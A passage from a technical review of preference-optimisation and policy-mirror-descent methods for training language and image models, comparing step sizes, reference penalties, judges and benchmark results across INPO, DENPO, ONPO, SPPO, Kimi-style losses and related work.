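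The method doesn't need exact win rates. For each uniform pair, the developer draws a third response from $\pi_t$ and asks the judge to compare it with each response in the pair. The difference between the two verdicts replaces the difference in win rates, and the gradient is still correct on average. In EGPO, the extragradient method, the developer uses this procedure for both the trial step and the real step, but draws the third response for the real step from the trial policy.

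Uniform sampling matters because it gives every logit the same weight. In the earlier cycle example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $\tau = 0.05$ and $\eta = 2$, a gradient step with uniform pairs raises C's probability to 0.13, as the exact update does. If the pairs come from the current policy and the learning rate stays the same, C's probability rises only to 0.107, and the log-ratio of C to A moves by 0.02 instead of 0.21.

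In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call sampling uniformly from a language model's responses impractical, because almost every random string of tokens is gibberish. They instead draw pairs from the current policy and analyse ordinary online IPO as gradient descent on the policy's parameters. They prove that the last policy converges if the reference penalty is strong enough relative to how quickly the policy responds to changes in its parameters. To remove that condition, they add the previous policy as a second anchor and let the inner loop solve each round only approximately. In the practical version, the second anchor is a slowly changing moving average of recent weights, so separate rounds aren't needed.

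### EGPO on a language model

Zhou and colleagues tested their single-step methods on gemma-2-2b-it, a small open chat model from Google. They fine-tuned one copy on general instructions and used it as both the reference and the starting policy. They trained a second copy on public preference datasets and used it as the judge. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. Every method was trained for 10 epochs with $\tau = 0.1$ and responses of up to 64 tokens.

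To approximate uniform sampling, they drew responses from the current policy at a temperature of 2, choosing each token from the 10 most likely. This temperature takes the square root of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, so odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1. The responses are more varied and mostly still readable, but their distribution is far from uniform. A response that was $e^{40}$ times as likely as another would still be about $e^{20}$ times as likely.

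The table gives win rates against the reference policy, according to the same judge that supplied the training labels.

| Method | Pairs for training | Epoch 1 | Best epoch | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | flattened policy | 62.5% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Nash-MD, single-step | flattened policy | 56.7% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Mirror descent, single-step | flattened policy | 55.5% | 72.8% | 70.7% |
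| MPO | current policy | 57.7% | 71.9% | 66.3% |
| Online IPO | current policy | 54.7% | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG | current policy | 53.3% | 55.2% | 53.1% |

In direct comparisons between selected checkpoints, EGPO won 53% to 58% of the time against single-step mirror descent and Nash-MD, and 51% to 53% of the time against MPO. As in the simulations, some of EGPO's lead may come from its extra computation.

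Nash-MD-PG is the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD that Munos and colleagues proposed for neural networks. Zhou and colleagues attribute its 18-point deficit to their formulation's advantage over nested optimisation. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because Nash-MD-PG also takes single gradient steps, and it uses a different loss, unflattened sampling and different training code. The gap between single-step mirror descent and online IPO is more informative, since those methods differ mainly in where their pairs come from. The method with flattened pairs leads by 6 points, which fits the calculation for rare responses. The comparison did not include INPO, which does fit a fixed target over a whole round.

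Each win rate averages 1,000 comparisons, but these cover only 100 prompts, and the best epoch is the one with the highest of ten noisy scores. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little. The same judge was also used in training, so the scores measure how well each method satisfied that judge, whose preferences may differ from people's.

All the methods used AdamW with the same peak learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The formula $\alpha = \eta\tau|\mathcal{Y}|/4$ can't convert this rate into a step size $\eta$, because it assumes plain gradient steps on a table with one logit per response. The experiment also doesn't show whether a different learning rate would have changed the methods' ranking.

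## What has been found in language models trained on preference pairs?

Most experiments on language models compare whole training methods, and few vary the step size η alone. The published runs use step sizes of 100 or more, far outside the range where the convergence theorems are informative, yet the model still improves over three to five rounds. In the widest sweep over η, published in 2026, INPO performed much worse when the step was too large.

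### INPO against earlier methods

Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3-8B, an open model Meta released in 2024, that had been fine-tuned on example answers but not on preferences. They trained it for three rounds on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. They used a reward model to judge the responses in some runs and a preference model in others.

The trained models were tested on three benchmarks that use other language models as judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and the results are statistically corrected for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions, and the same judge compares the answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. These benchmarks and judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are now useful mainly for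 comparing methods that started from the same model.

| Method | Training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
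| INPO | preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

INPO beats iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 14.1 points with the preference model and by 9.3 points with the reward model. Zhang and colleagues see the better results with the preference model as evidence for dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. But the reward model's scores can't produce a preference cycle, so about two thirds of INPO's lead remains when there are no cycles to handle. That part may come from the form of the loss or from better tuning.

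The training did not damage the model's other abilities overall. The average score on six academic benchmarks rose from 55.5 to 60.0 with INPO, compared with 59.5 for SPPO and 58.8 for iterative DPO. Most of INPO's gain came from TruthfulQA (53.4 to 64.9), which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and from school mathematics (73.4 to 80.8). The score on graduate-level science fell slightly, from 30.2 to 28.9.

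The gains were smaller when training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. INPO reached 41.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 39.2% for SPPO and 35.4% for iterative DPO. INPO barely changed the average score on academic benchmarks, from 57.8 to 57.9, and lowered the score for following explicit instructions from 47.6 to 42.6. SPPO and iterative DPO lowered the instruction-following score by similar amounts.

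### What a step size of 200 implies

Zhang and colleagues tried five values of their parameter, equivalent to step sizes η of 10, 100, 133, 200 and 500, and chose 200. They set τ so that ητ = 1/3, which makes τ about 0.0017. As worked out earlier, the target is then 100 nats for every pair, and in one exact round a lead of five percentage points in win rate would multiply a response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

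At these settings, the theorems guarantee nothing useful. In the INPO bound on the last policy, the error terms from three rounds add up to

$$8\eta^2\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{4}{9}\right) \approx 676{,}000 \text{ nats}$$

With exact updates, the KL divergence it limits can never exceed 1,200 nats. The regret argument limits the duality gap of the average policy to about 200, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 3. The step size that minimises this bound for three rounds would be 20, even if the strongest challenger were as far from the reference as possible. The guarantee for magnetic mirror descent, which covers all preferences and starting points, would require a step size of about 0.007, some 30,000 times smaller than the chosen one.

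At least one theoretical standard allows larger steps than the one chosen. At this τ, the decaying schedule in Zhang and colleagues' last-iterate theorem would use steps of 400, 300 and 240 in the three rounds. But the theorem's bound after three rounds is 2.9 million nats, and the schedule only becomes useful in runs of many thousands of rounds.

All these figures assume exact updates, but short rounds of training probably move the policy much less than exact updates would. When Nan and colleagues re-implemented INPO, a round had about 109 optimiser steps.

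The search doesn't show the effect of η, because Zhang and colleagues published no scores for the four values they rejected. They also tied τ to η, so every larger step size came with a proportionally weaker reference penalty and therefore a different target Nash policy.

### Three rounds are a weak test of the reference penalty

Zhang and colleagues also trained INPO with τ set to zero in the loss. The scores were slightly lower with both judges:

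| Training judge | Reference penalty | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | yes | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| Reward model | no | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
| Preference model | yes | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |
| Preference model | no | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |

All six differences favour the penalty, but they come from only two pairs of training runs. When Nan and colleagues repeated INPO training with three random seeds, the standard deviation between runs, excluding the largest step sizes, was 0.5 to 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and about 2 on Arena-Hard, depending on η. Most of the six differences are about that size.

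There is also little reason to expect the penalty to have a large effect in three rounds. With exact updates at η = 200, the final policy weights the past win rates by 200, 133 and 89, which add up to 422. Without the penalty, each round has a weight of 200, and the total is 600. The penalty therefore reduces the total movement by about 30%. If each round covers only 1% of the distance to its target, the reduction is about 0.3%.

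### A sweep over the step size

Nan and colleagues give the clearest evidence on large steps. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO and with Direct ENPO (DENPO), a practical version of their exploratory method ENPO. They used 20,000 prompts in each round and trained each configuration three times. A reward model supplied the preferences.

Like ENPO, DENPO pairs a response from an earlier policy with one from the explorer, and adds a term that keeps the new policy close to the last one. It estimates each response's win rate from four comparisons with the current policy's responses. Each pair's target is η times the difference between the two estimates, so it is zero when the responses do equally well. The explorer trains on a DPO-style loss that favours whichever response gained more probability in the latest update.

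The table gives the means and standard deviations of the scores over the three runs, after three rounds. The starting model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 36.4% on Arena-Hard.

| η | τ | ητ | INPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 1/3 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 50.8 ± 1.9 | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 2/3 | 44.2 ± 1.8 | 48.6 ± 2.0 | 45.5 ± 0.9 | 53.1 ± 2.2 |
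| 533 | 0.00125 | 2/3 | 39.6 ± 1.8 | 38.7 ± 2.4 | 47.5 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 2/3 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 17.7 ± 5.4 | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

INPO performed worse with every increase in the step size η. At the largest step size, all three runs scored below the starting model on every benchmark, and the MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 5.38.

However, only the first two rows vary η with τ held fixed, and their difference is within the variation between runs. In the last three rows, τ halves each time η doubles. The anchors in the loss are the same across these rows and only the target differs, rising from 133 to 533 nats, but the smaller τ also weakens the reference penalty. Zhang and colleagues lost only one or two points on AlpacaEval 2.0 when they removed the penalty altogether at η = 200. If that result holds here, the weaker penalty explains little of the 17-point fall,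 and the larger step is the more likely cause.

The size of the effect also suggests how η works in practice. An optimiser such as AdamW largely cancels the size of the gradient, so doubling the target would change little if pairs stayed far from their targets. The scores changed a lot, which suggests that at the smaller settings some pairs got close enough to their targets for their updates to slow down. The policy would then have moved by tens of nats on those pairs, which is possible without large changes in the probabilities of individual tokens when responses are hundreds of tokens long. Alternatively, the training setup may not have cancelled the size of the gradient.

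The fall is probably not the oscillation that theory predicts for cyclic preferences, because the training judge was a reward model. The policy may have over-fitted to the judge, or the loss may have lowered the probability of both responses in a pair and moved the policy towards text that no pair covers. The reward model's scores would help to distinguish these causes. Rising scores alongside falling benchmark results would suggest over-fitting, while a fall in both would suggest damage from the update itself.

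DENPO, by contrast, improved slightly with larger steps. Nan and colleagues credit its stabilising term and active exploration, but the response pairs and targets also changed in the comparison, so we can't tell which of these matters most. Theory doesn't explain the result either, because for τ = 0.000625 the theorem behind ENPO uses a step size of 0.00125, about 850,000 times smaller than DENPO's best setting.

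INPO did best overall with the smallest step size tested and DENPO with the largest, so each might have done better outside the tested range. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads INPO by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, but at η = 133 INPO is slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2.0. A comparison at one shared step size could therefore have favoured either method.

### What happens after the third round

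Nan and colleagues extended their strongest INPO run, which used one seed, to six rounds to match the computing time of three DENPO rounds. A DENPO round took about 16 GPU-hours and an INPO round about 7. The table compares the scores after round six with the highest score from any of the six rounds.

| INPO, one seed | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six rounds | 45.2 | 51.8 | 7.08 |
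| After round 6 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 6.66 |

After six rounds, most of the gain on MT-Bench had disappeared, and the Arena-Hard score was below the starting model's 36.4%. This result comes from a single seed, so it can't establish how common such a decline is. But it shows that training can still become unstable after three rounds of good results, and that the last policy can be a poor one to keep.

A smaller sign of this appeared within the first three rounds. Averaged over three seeds, INPO's Arena-Hard score fell from 52.4% after round two to 50.8% after round three. That drop is too small to mean much on its own, but Zhang and colleagues stopped at three rounds, so they would have missed most of any slow decline.

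It is unclear from the six-round run whether the policy would recover, keep getting worse or swing back and forth. The run also used the same reward model throughout, which gave the policy more time to exploit that model's errors.

### Optimism and past opponents

ONPO, the optimistic method, has no reference penalty, so changing its η doesn't change τ. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues searched step sizes from 10 to 200 and chose 100, although their theorem allows at most 1/2. They trained the same Llama model as in the first INPO experiment for five rounds, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, another open model, for three. The same preference model judged both models.

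| Method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Llama, Arena-Hard (%) | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Mistral, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 31.9 | 32.0 | 22.2 |
| SPPO | 38.5 | 32.9 | 33.1 | 24.5 |
| INPO | 44.2 | 37.0 | 35.3 | 25.3 |
| ONPO | 48.6 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 29.7 |

Zhang and colleagues see the gains as support for their faster convergence bound. But the experiment tests the last policy, which that bound does not cover. ONPO also fits two policies per round, so it trains more on the same data. With exact updates, its last policy counts the most recent win rates twice, so after three rounds it has moved as far as plain mirror descent would in four if the win rates stayed the same. The gains could come from better anticipation of the opponent, more training or a larger total step.

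With Mistral, they also varied η from 67 to 200, and ONPO beat the best baseline on both benchmarks throughout. This sweep isolates the effect of η better than INPO's search because τ stays at zero. However, it covers only a factor of three, so it does not show what happens at much smaller or larger step sizes. For INPO, Nan and colleagues saw little difference over a factor of two.

A different approach is to train against several opponents at once. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a single opponent causes oscillation and narrow exploration. In their method, MNPO, the opponents can be earlier versions of the policy. With $n-1$ opponents $\pi_j$, the basic update is

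$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \Big(\prod_j \pi_j(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_j P(y \succ \pi_j)\Big)$$

The policy therefore stays close to the geometric average of its opponents and moves according to its average win rate against them. Wu and colleagues report that MNPO outperforms earlier Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks, including when annotators have different preferences. Their convergence guarantee again covers the average policy. They also propose a version with several different judges, but they have no formal guarantee for it.

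The three-way cycle suggests that training against past policies helps, but not enough to guarantee stability. Suppose there is no reference penalty and the opponents are the last two policies, weighted equally. For small steps, the policy still spirals outwards, but its squared distance from the Nash policy grows about 59% as fast per round as with plain mirror descent. Part of this improvement comes from slower movement, since the policy also goes around the cycle at only two thirds of the speed.

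Anyone reusing MNPO's settings needs to check which formula η comes from, because its meaning changes. In the update above, a larger η means a larger step. In the loss that Wu and colleagues derive from it, the target is $1/(2\eta)$, as in the INPO paper, so a larger η means a smaller step. A value of 0.01 would be a tiny step in the update but a step size of 100 in the loss.

### The reference's share in image models

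*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapts INPO to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, two diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The method, Diff.-NPO, keeps INPO's two anchors but replaces the squared loss with a logistic one, as in DPO. For each prompt, the model generates eight images. Five automatic scorers rank them, and the images with the best and worst average rank form the training pair.

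Hu and colleagues varied ητ, the share of the reference policy in the anchor, for Stable Diffusion 1.5. When ητ is 1, the reference policy is the only anchor, which makes the method an online form of DPO. The table gives scores from three of the five scorers.

| Share of the reference, ητ | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.26 | 0.686 | 5.75 |
| 8/9 | 21.40 | 0.800 | 5.79 |
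| 1/2 | 21.48 | 0.890 | 5.88 |
| 1/3 | 21.34 | 0.782 | 5.79 |
| 1/9 | 21.29 | 0.810 | 5.90 |

They describe a rise and then a fall, with the best overall result at one half, but the pattern is less regular because two of these three scores are higher at 1/9 than at 1/3. The evidence is strongest against using the reference as the only anchor, which gave the lowest score on all three measures.

This sweep varies the reference penalty rather than the step size. In the logistic loss, the coefficient β sets how strongly preferences move the policy in one round, and the ratio only sets how the anchoring is divided between the two policies. If β stays fixed, a smaller ratio lowers the reference penalty τ but leaves the step size unchanged. The algorithm also damps its updates by blending each new policy with the previous one. The previous policy's weight grows from almost nothing to one half over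 the first 500 steps, so late updates are roughly half as large as the loss alone would produce.

With a share of one half, Diff.-NPO's images beat those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 78.5% of comparisons on one test set, averaged over the five scorers. Online DPO's images did so in 74.8%. With SDXL, the figures were 77.7% and 74.2%. The same five scorers were also used to choose the training pairs, so these results measure how well each method did on those scorers rather than whether people would prefer the images.

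Replacing the logistic loss with INPO's squared loss gave clearly worse results. On CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, the win rate fell from 60.3% to 54.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the proof, which assumes random pairs, and training, which uses the best and worst of eight samples. INPO's own experiments have the same mismatch. However, the result also depends on the size of the squared loss's target, and a smaller target might have worked better.

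### Judges can change the effective step

Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train two models on 60,000 prompts, with PairRM, a model of only 0.4 billion parameters, as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, SPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to 28.5% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 38.8%, gains of more than 11 points. They report that iterative DPO and IPO tended to get worse on other benchmarks as they were optimised for PairRM's preferences, while SPPO's gains carried over. This is direct evidence that a model can score higher with its training judge without getting better overall.

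SPPO's target scales with both the step size η and the margin by which the estimated win rate exceeds one half, so a judge that overstates every margin by 50% changes the target as much as a 50% larger step size would. The size of the updates that a given η produces can therefore depend on the judge. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticises these margins as uncalibrated and adjusts them based on how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

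Noise in the win-rate estimates also matters. In the ONPO paper, Zhang and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 in a response's estimated win rate takes more than 100 comparisons. At η = 100, an error of 0.1 shifts SPPO's target by 10 nats.

Reported scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Nan and colleagues evaluated Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0, it scored 34.8% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 28.6% with GPT-4 Turbo. On Arena-Hard, the same model scored 36.4% in their evaluation with GPT-4o-mini, but 21.2% in the INPO paper with GPT-4 Turbo. Such gaps are larger than most differences between training methods, so scores from different papers can't be ranked together.

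### Response length and unequal tuning

Judges may favour longer answers whether or not they are better. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for this, but the Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores here are uncorrected. Length also affects training, because the same step size η requires a larger change per token in short responses. If the winner and the loser share a 100-nat target equally, two 50-token responses must each change by an average of 1 nat per token, but two 500-token responses by only 0.1.

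The benchmarks are also too small to settle close comparisons. If each prompt is an independent win or loss, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.7 percentage points for 805 AlpacaEval prompts and 2.2 for 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Testing two models on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs. The tables in the INPO and ONPO papers give a single score for each method.

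Unequal tuning is harder to correct for. In the INPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for their own method and implemented iterative DPO and SPPO from public code. Their later ONPO experiments used the same starting model and preference model, yet SPPO's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32.8% to 38.5%. That increase is more than half of INPO's original lead over SPPO. INPO gained only 1.6 points, and iterative DPO stayed about the same. The number of rounds and different settings for SPPO may each explain part of the change.

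The same caution applies to β in iterative DPO, which Tsai and colleagues did not vary. A weak result at one value of β may only mean that the value was a bad choice for that judge and number of rounds.

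## What has been found in models trained with the same update on rewards?

Policy mirror descent is the same update with a reward $r(y)$ in place of the win rate. Without a reference penalty, it is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\, r(y)\big)$$

Developers have applied the same update to far larger models than those in the preference experiments, mostly to teach them to solve problems with checkable answers. These models were trained on rewards rather than preference pairs. Because this training involves no preference cycles, we can't learn about oscillation from the results, but we can see what can happen when a developer combines a large step size with a small sample of responses.

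### Kimi k1.5 and K2

Moonshot AI describes the training algorithm in *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) as a variant of online policy mirror descent. In each round, the model writes several responses to a problem, and the update keeps the new policy close only to the previous round's policy. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Code is correct if it passes the test cases. For mathematics, a reward model compares the answer with a reference solution, and in manual spot checks it was right about 98.5% of the time.

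Taking the logarithm of the update gives a target for each response:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\, r(y) - \log Z_t, \qquad Z_t = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[e^{\eta r(y)}\big]$$

The loss treats each response separately, so the log-partition term $\log Z_t$ doesn't cancel. Moonshot could have estimated it from the sampled rewards, but found that $\eta$ times their mean, $\bar r$, worked well in practice. The loss is then

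$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\,[r(y) - \bar r]\right)^2\right]$$

Expanding the square and rescaling shows that minimising this loss is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[(r(y) - \bar r)\log\pi(y) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^2\right]$$

The first term favours responses that did better than average. The step size $\eta$ appears only in the second term, which pulls the policy back towards $\pi_t$. This pull is zero at the start of a round, so in this form $\eta$ doesn't affect the first gradient step.

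Moonshot kept the same loss for its next model, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025). Some of K2's rewards measure correctness, but for creative writing and other subjective tasks, the model ranks its own responses by comparing them in pairs. The loss still uses one reward per response. Moonshot also limited response length and added a loss on hand-picked examples to prevent forgetting.

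Both descriptions of the algorithm specify only that the weight on the KL divergence is positive, so they give no value from which to calculate a step size. The Kimi models show that the update can work at scale, but not how its step size affects training. The later *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) adds a rule to the loss that discards the gradient from any token whose log-ratio to the old policy falls outside a fixed range. Moonshot calls this rule essential for stability in long tasks that involve tools.

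### What the mean reward changes

In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the target policy of the Kimi loss. By Jensen's inequality, $\log Z_t$ is never smaller than $\eta\bar r$. For small $\eta$ the gap is negligible, at about $\eta^2/2$ times the variance of the rewards. If 10% of the responses to a problem are correct, $\log Z_t$ is 0.0105 and $\eta\bar r$ is 0.0100 when $\eta = 0.1$, but they are 7.7 and 1.0 when $\eta = 10$.

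Subtracting too little makes every target too high. With $\eta = 10$, the target for a correct response is 9 nats, which would make it 8,100 times as likely and raise the total probability of correct responses from 0.1 to 810. No policy can do that, so the minimiser has to compromise. If $\rho(y) = \pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)$, it satisfies

$$\log\rho(y) + x\,\rho(y) = \eta\,[r(y) - \bar r]$$

where $x$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. (Xu and colleagues write the solution with the Lambert W function, the inverse of $we^w$.) This equation has the same form as the one for χPO, the offline method with an added χ² penalty. The Kimi loss turns out to have such a penalty without anyone putting it there. With unlimited data, its minimiser is the exact solution of

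$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) - \frac{x}{2\eta}\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

As $\eta$ grows, the weight on the KL divergence falls to zero, but the weight on the χ² divergence doesn't. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of responses are correct, the χ² weight approaches $p(1-p)/2$.

The penalty restrains the policy most when few answers are correct, even though that weight is small when $p$ is small, because the χ² divergence becomes very large. If the update raises the success rate from $p$ to $q$, the divergence is $(q-p)^2/(p(1-p))$, and the penalty approaches $(q-p)^2/2$. The net gain from raising $q$ a little further is then $1-(q-p)$ per unit, which starts at 1 and falls to $p$ as $q$ approaches 1. If only 1% of responses were correct to begin with, there is almost no pressure to remove the last wrong answers.

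### One update in numbers

The table shows the success rate after one full update with $\eta = 10$, assuming unlimited samples.

| Success rate before | After the exact update | After the mean-reward update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 26% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 75% |
| 50% | 99.995% | 99.7% |

In the 10% case, the exact update makes each correct response 10 times as likely and each wrong one about 2,200 times less likely. The mean-reward update makes correct responses 7.5 times as likely and wrong ones only 3.5 times less likely.

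The mean-reward update's caution slows learning only a little here. A problem that starts at 1% reaches 26% after one round and about 95% after two. The exact update is still faster with unlimited samples, so any advantage of the mean-reward version must come from how the two behave when samples are scarce.

### Which target is easier to estimate?

Suppose a problem has a 1% success rate and the model writes 16 responses. About 85% of the time, none is correct, and both methods leave the policy unchanged on that problem. About 14% of the time, exactly one is correct. Xu and colleagues estimate the baseline for each response from the other 15, so with $\eta = 10$ both methods give the correct response a target of +10.

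With the mean reward, each of the 15 wrong responses has a target of −0.67, which makes it about half as likely. With the estimated log-partition term, the target is −7.3, which makes it about 1,500 times less likely. The exact term would give a target of −5.4, but the estimate usually gives either 0 or about −7.3, depending on whether a correct response happened to be sampled.

For 0/1 rewards, Xu and colleagues bound the average squared error in these targets. With $n$ responses per problem, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for the exact target is of order

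$$\min\left(\eta^2,\; \frac{e^{2\eta}\,p}{n}\right) \;\text{ if } n \text{ is below about } \frac{1}{p}, \qquad \frac{1-p}{p\,n} \;\text{ if it is above}$$

When correct answers are scarce, the error can grow exponentially with the step size $\eta$ until it reaches an upper limit of $\eta^2$. With enough responses, the error no longer depends on $\eta$.

For the mean-reward target, the sampling error is of order $\eta^2 p(1-p)/n$. The targets for correct responses are also higher than any policy can reach, which adds a systematic error. A refined bound shows that this systematic error doesn't prevent the fitted policy from approaching the intended one as $n$ grows, because probabilities must sum to one, which brings the log-ratios back down.

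The exact target is therefore worse to fit when the number of responses $n$ is smaller than about $1/p$, where $p$ is the success rate. For 16 responses, that means a success rate below roughly 6%. On easier problems, or with many more responses, the exact target may be better, because the bound for the mean-reward target still grows with $\eta^2$. In simulations with $\eta = 20$ and success rates from 1% to 20%, the exact target had a much larger error when both the success rate and the number of responses were low.

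### Experiments on two Qwen models

Xu and colleagues trained two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B for 495 rounds and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for 300, on a public set of mathematics problems. Each round used 512 problems with 16 responses each, and the optimiser made one pass over these responses in 16 steps. At the last step, the responses came from a policy 15 updates old.

The main baseline was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard method that also compares each response with its group's average but clips changes in token probabilities. GSPO, a later variant, clips per response instead of per token. In an on-policy run, the model generated new responses for every optimiser step.

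The tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Scores are percentages, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The rewards in these runs were +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which is twice the gap between 1 and 0. The step sizes in the table include that factor of two, so a KL weight of 0.01 becomes $\eta = 200$.

| Model | Method | KL weight | η | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
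|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | – | – | 17.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| | GSPO | – | – | 15.5 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| | On-policy | – | – | 18.7 | 18.3 | 18.5 |
| | Mean reward | 0.02 | 100 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| | Mean reward | 0.01 | 200 | 17.6 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| | Mean reward | 0.005 | 400 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | – | – | 36.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| | GSPO | – | – | 53.3 | 34.6 | 44.0 |
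| | Mean reward | 0.1 | 20 | 50.8 | 37.2 | 44.0 |
| | Mean reward | 0.01 | 200 | 50.0 | 35.1 | 42.6 |

The mean-reward method clearly beat GRPO on both models but only tied with GSPO on the larger one. On the smaller model, it did about as well as on-policy training, which took about 4.5 times as long per token. Its main advantage may be that it tolerates old responses, so the developer can generate them in large, efficient batches.

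The scores don't rise or fall steadily with the step size. On the smaller model, step sizes of 100 and 400 tie and 200 is two points lower. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a model that goes from never solving one problem to always solving it gains 1.7 points on the two-year average. The table has one score per setting, and the differences between step sizes are too small to support a ranking.

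One might also expect the step size to have a weak effect, because Xu and colleagues multiply the loss by the KL weight to keep the gradient at a similar size in every run. The step size then matters only once the policy has moved, as in the rescaled Kimi loss. With $\eta = 400$, a correct and a wrong response to the same problem should end up hundreds of nats further apart, but 16 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ probably don't bring them near that.

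### Why did the exact target collapse?

Training on the estimated exact target was highly unstable, and runs could collapse even with a much smaller step size than Xu and colleagues used for the mean-reward version. They attribute the difference to estimation error and the missing χ² penalty. As evidence, they report that the largest drops in log-probability within a round were smaller with the mean reward and grew as accuracy improved, as the theory predicts.

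The direction of the first gradient suggests another contributing cause. In the group with one correct response out of 16, the mean-reward targets sum to zero, but the exact targets average −6.2, so training on the exact targets lowers the probability of the sampled text overall. A short round may end before the rest of the loss corrects this, and the lost probability can go to text that nobody has checked.

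However, estimating the log-partition term can work. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of regression in a method called OAPL. It outperformed GRPO on three mathematics competitions, even though GRPO had a correction for old responses. In coding experiments, training stayed stable with responses from a version of the model about 400 gradient steps behind the one being trained.

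Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They point out that OAPL, as implemented, uses a smaller step size to estimate the log-partition term than to set the KL penalty. With a small step size, the estimate is close to the mean reward, so OAPL behaves partly like the Kimi method.

Their analysis also shows how sensitive the update is to the baseline. The update is more cautious than exact mirror descent if the exponentials of the targets average more than 1 under $\pi_t$, and more aggressive if they average less than 1. Using the mean reward as the baseline always makes the update more cautious when rewards vary, while an estimated log-partition term can make it more cautious or more aggressive. In the example with one correct response out of 16, estimating $Z_t$ from the whole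 group makes it about six times too large, so the update is more aggressive.

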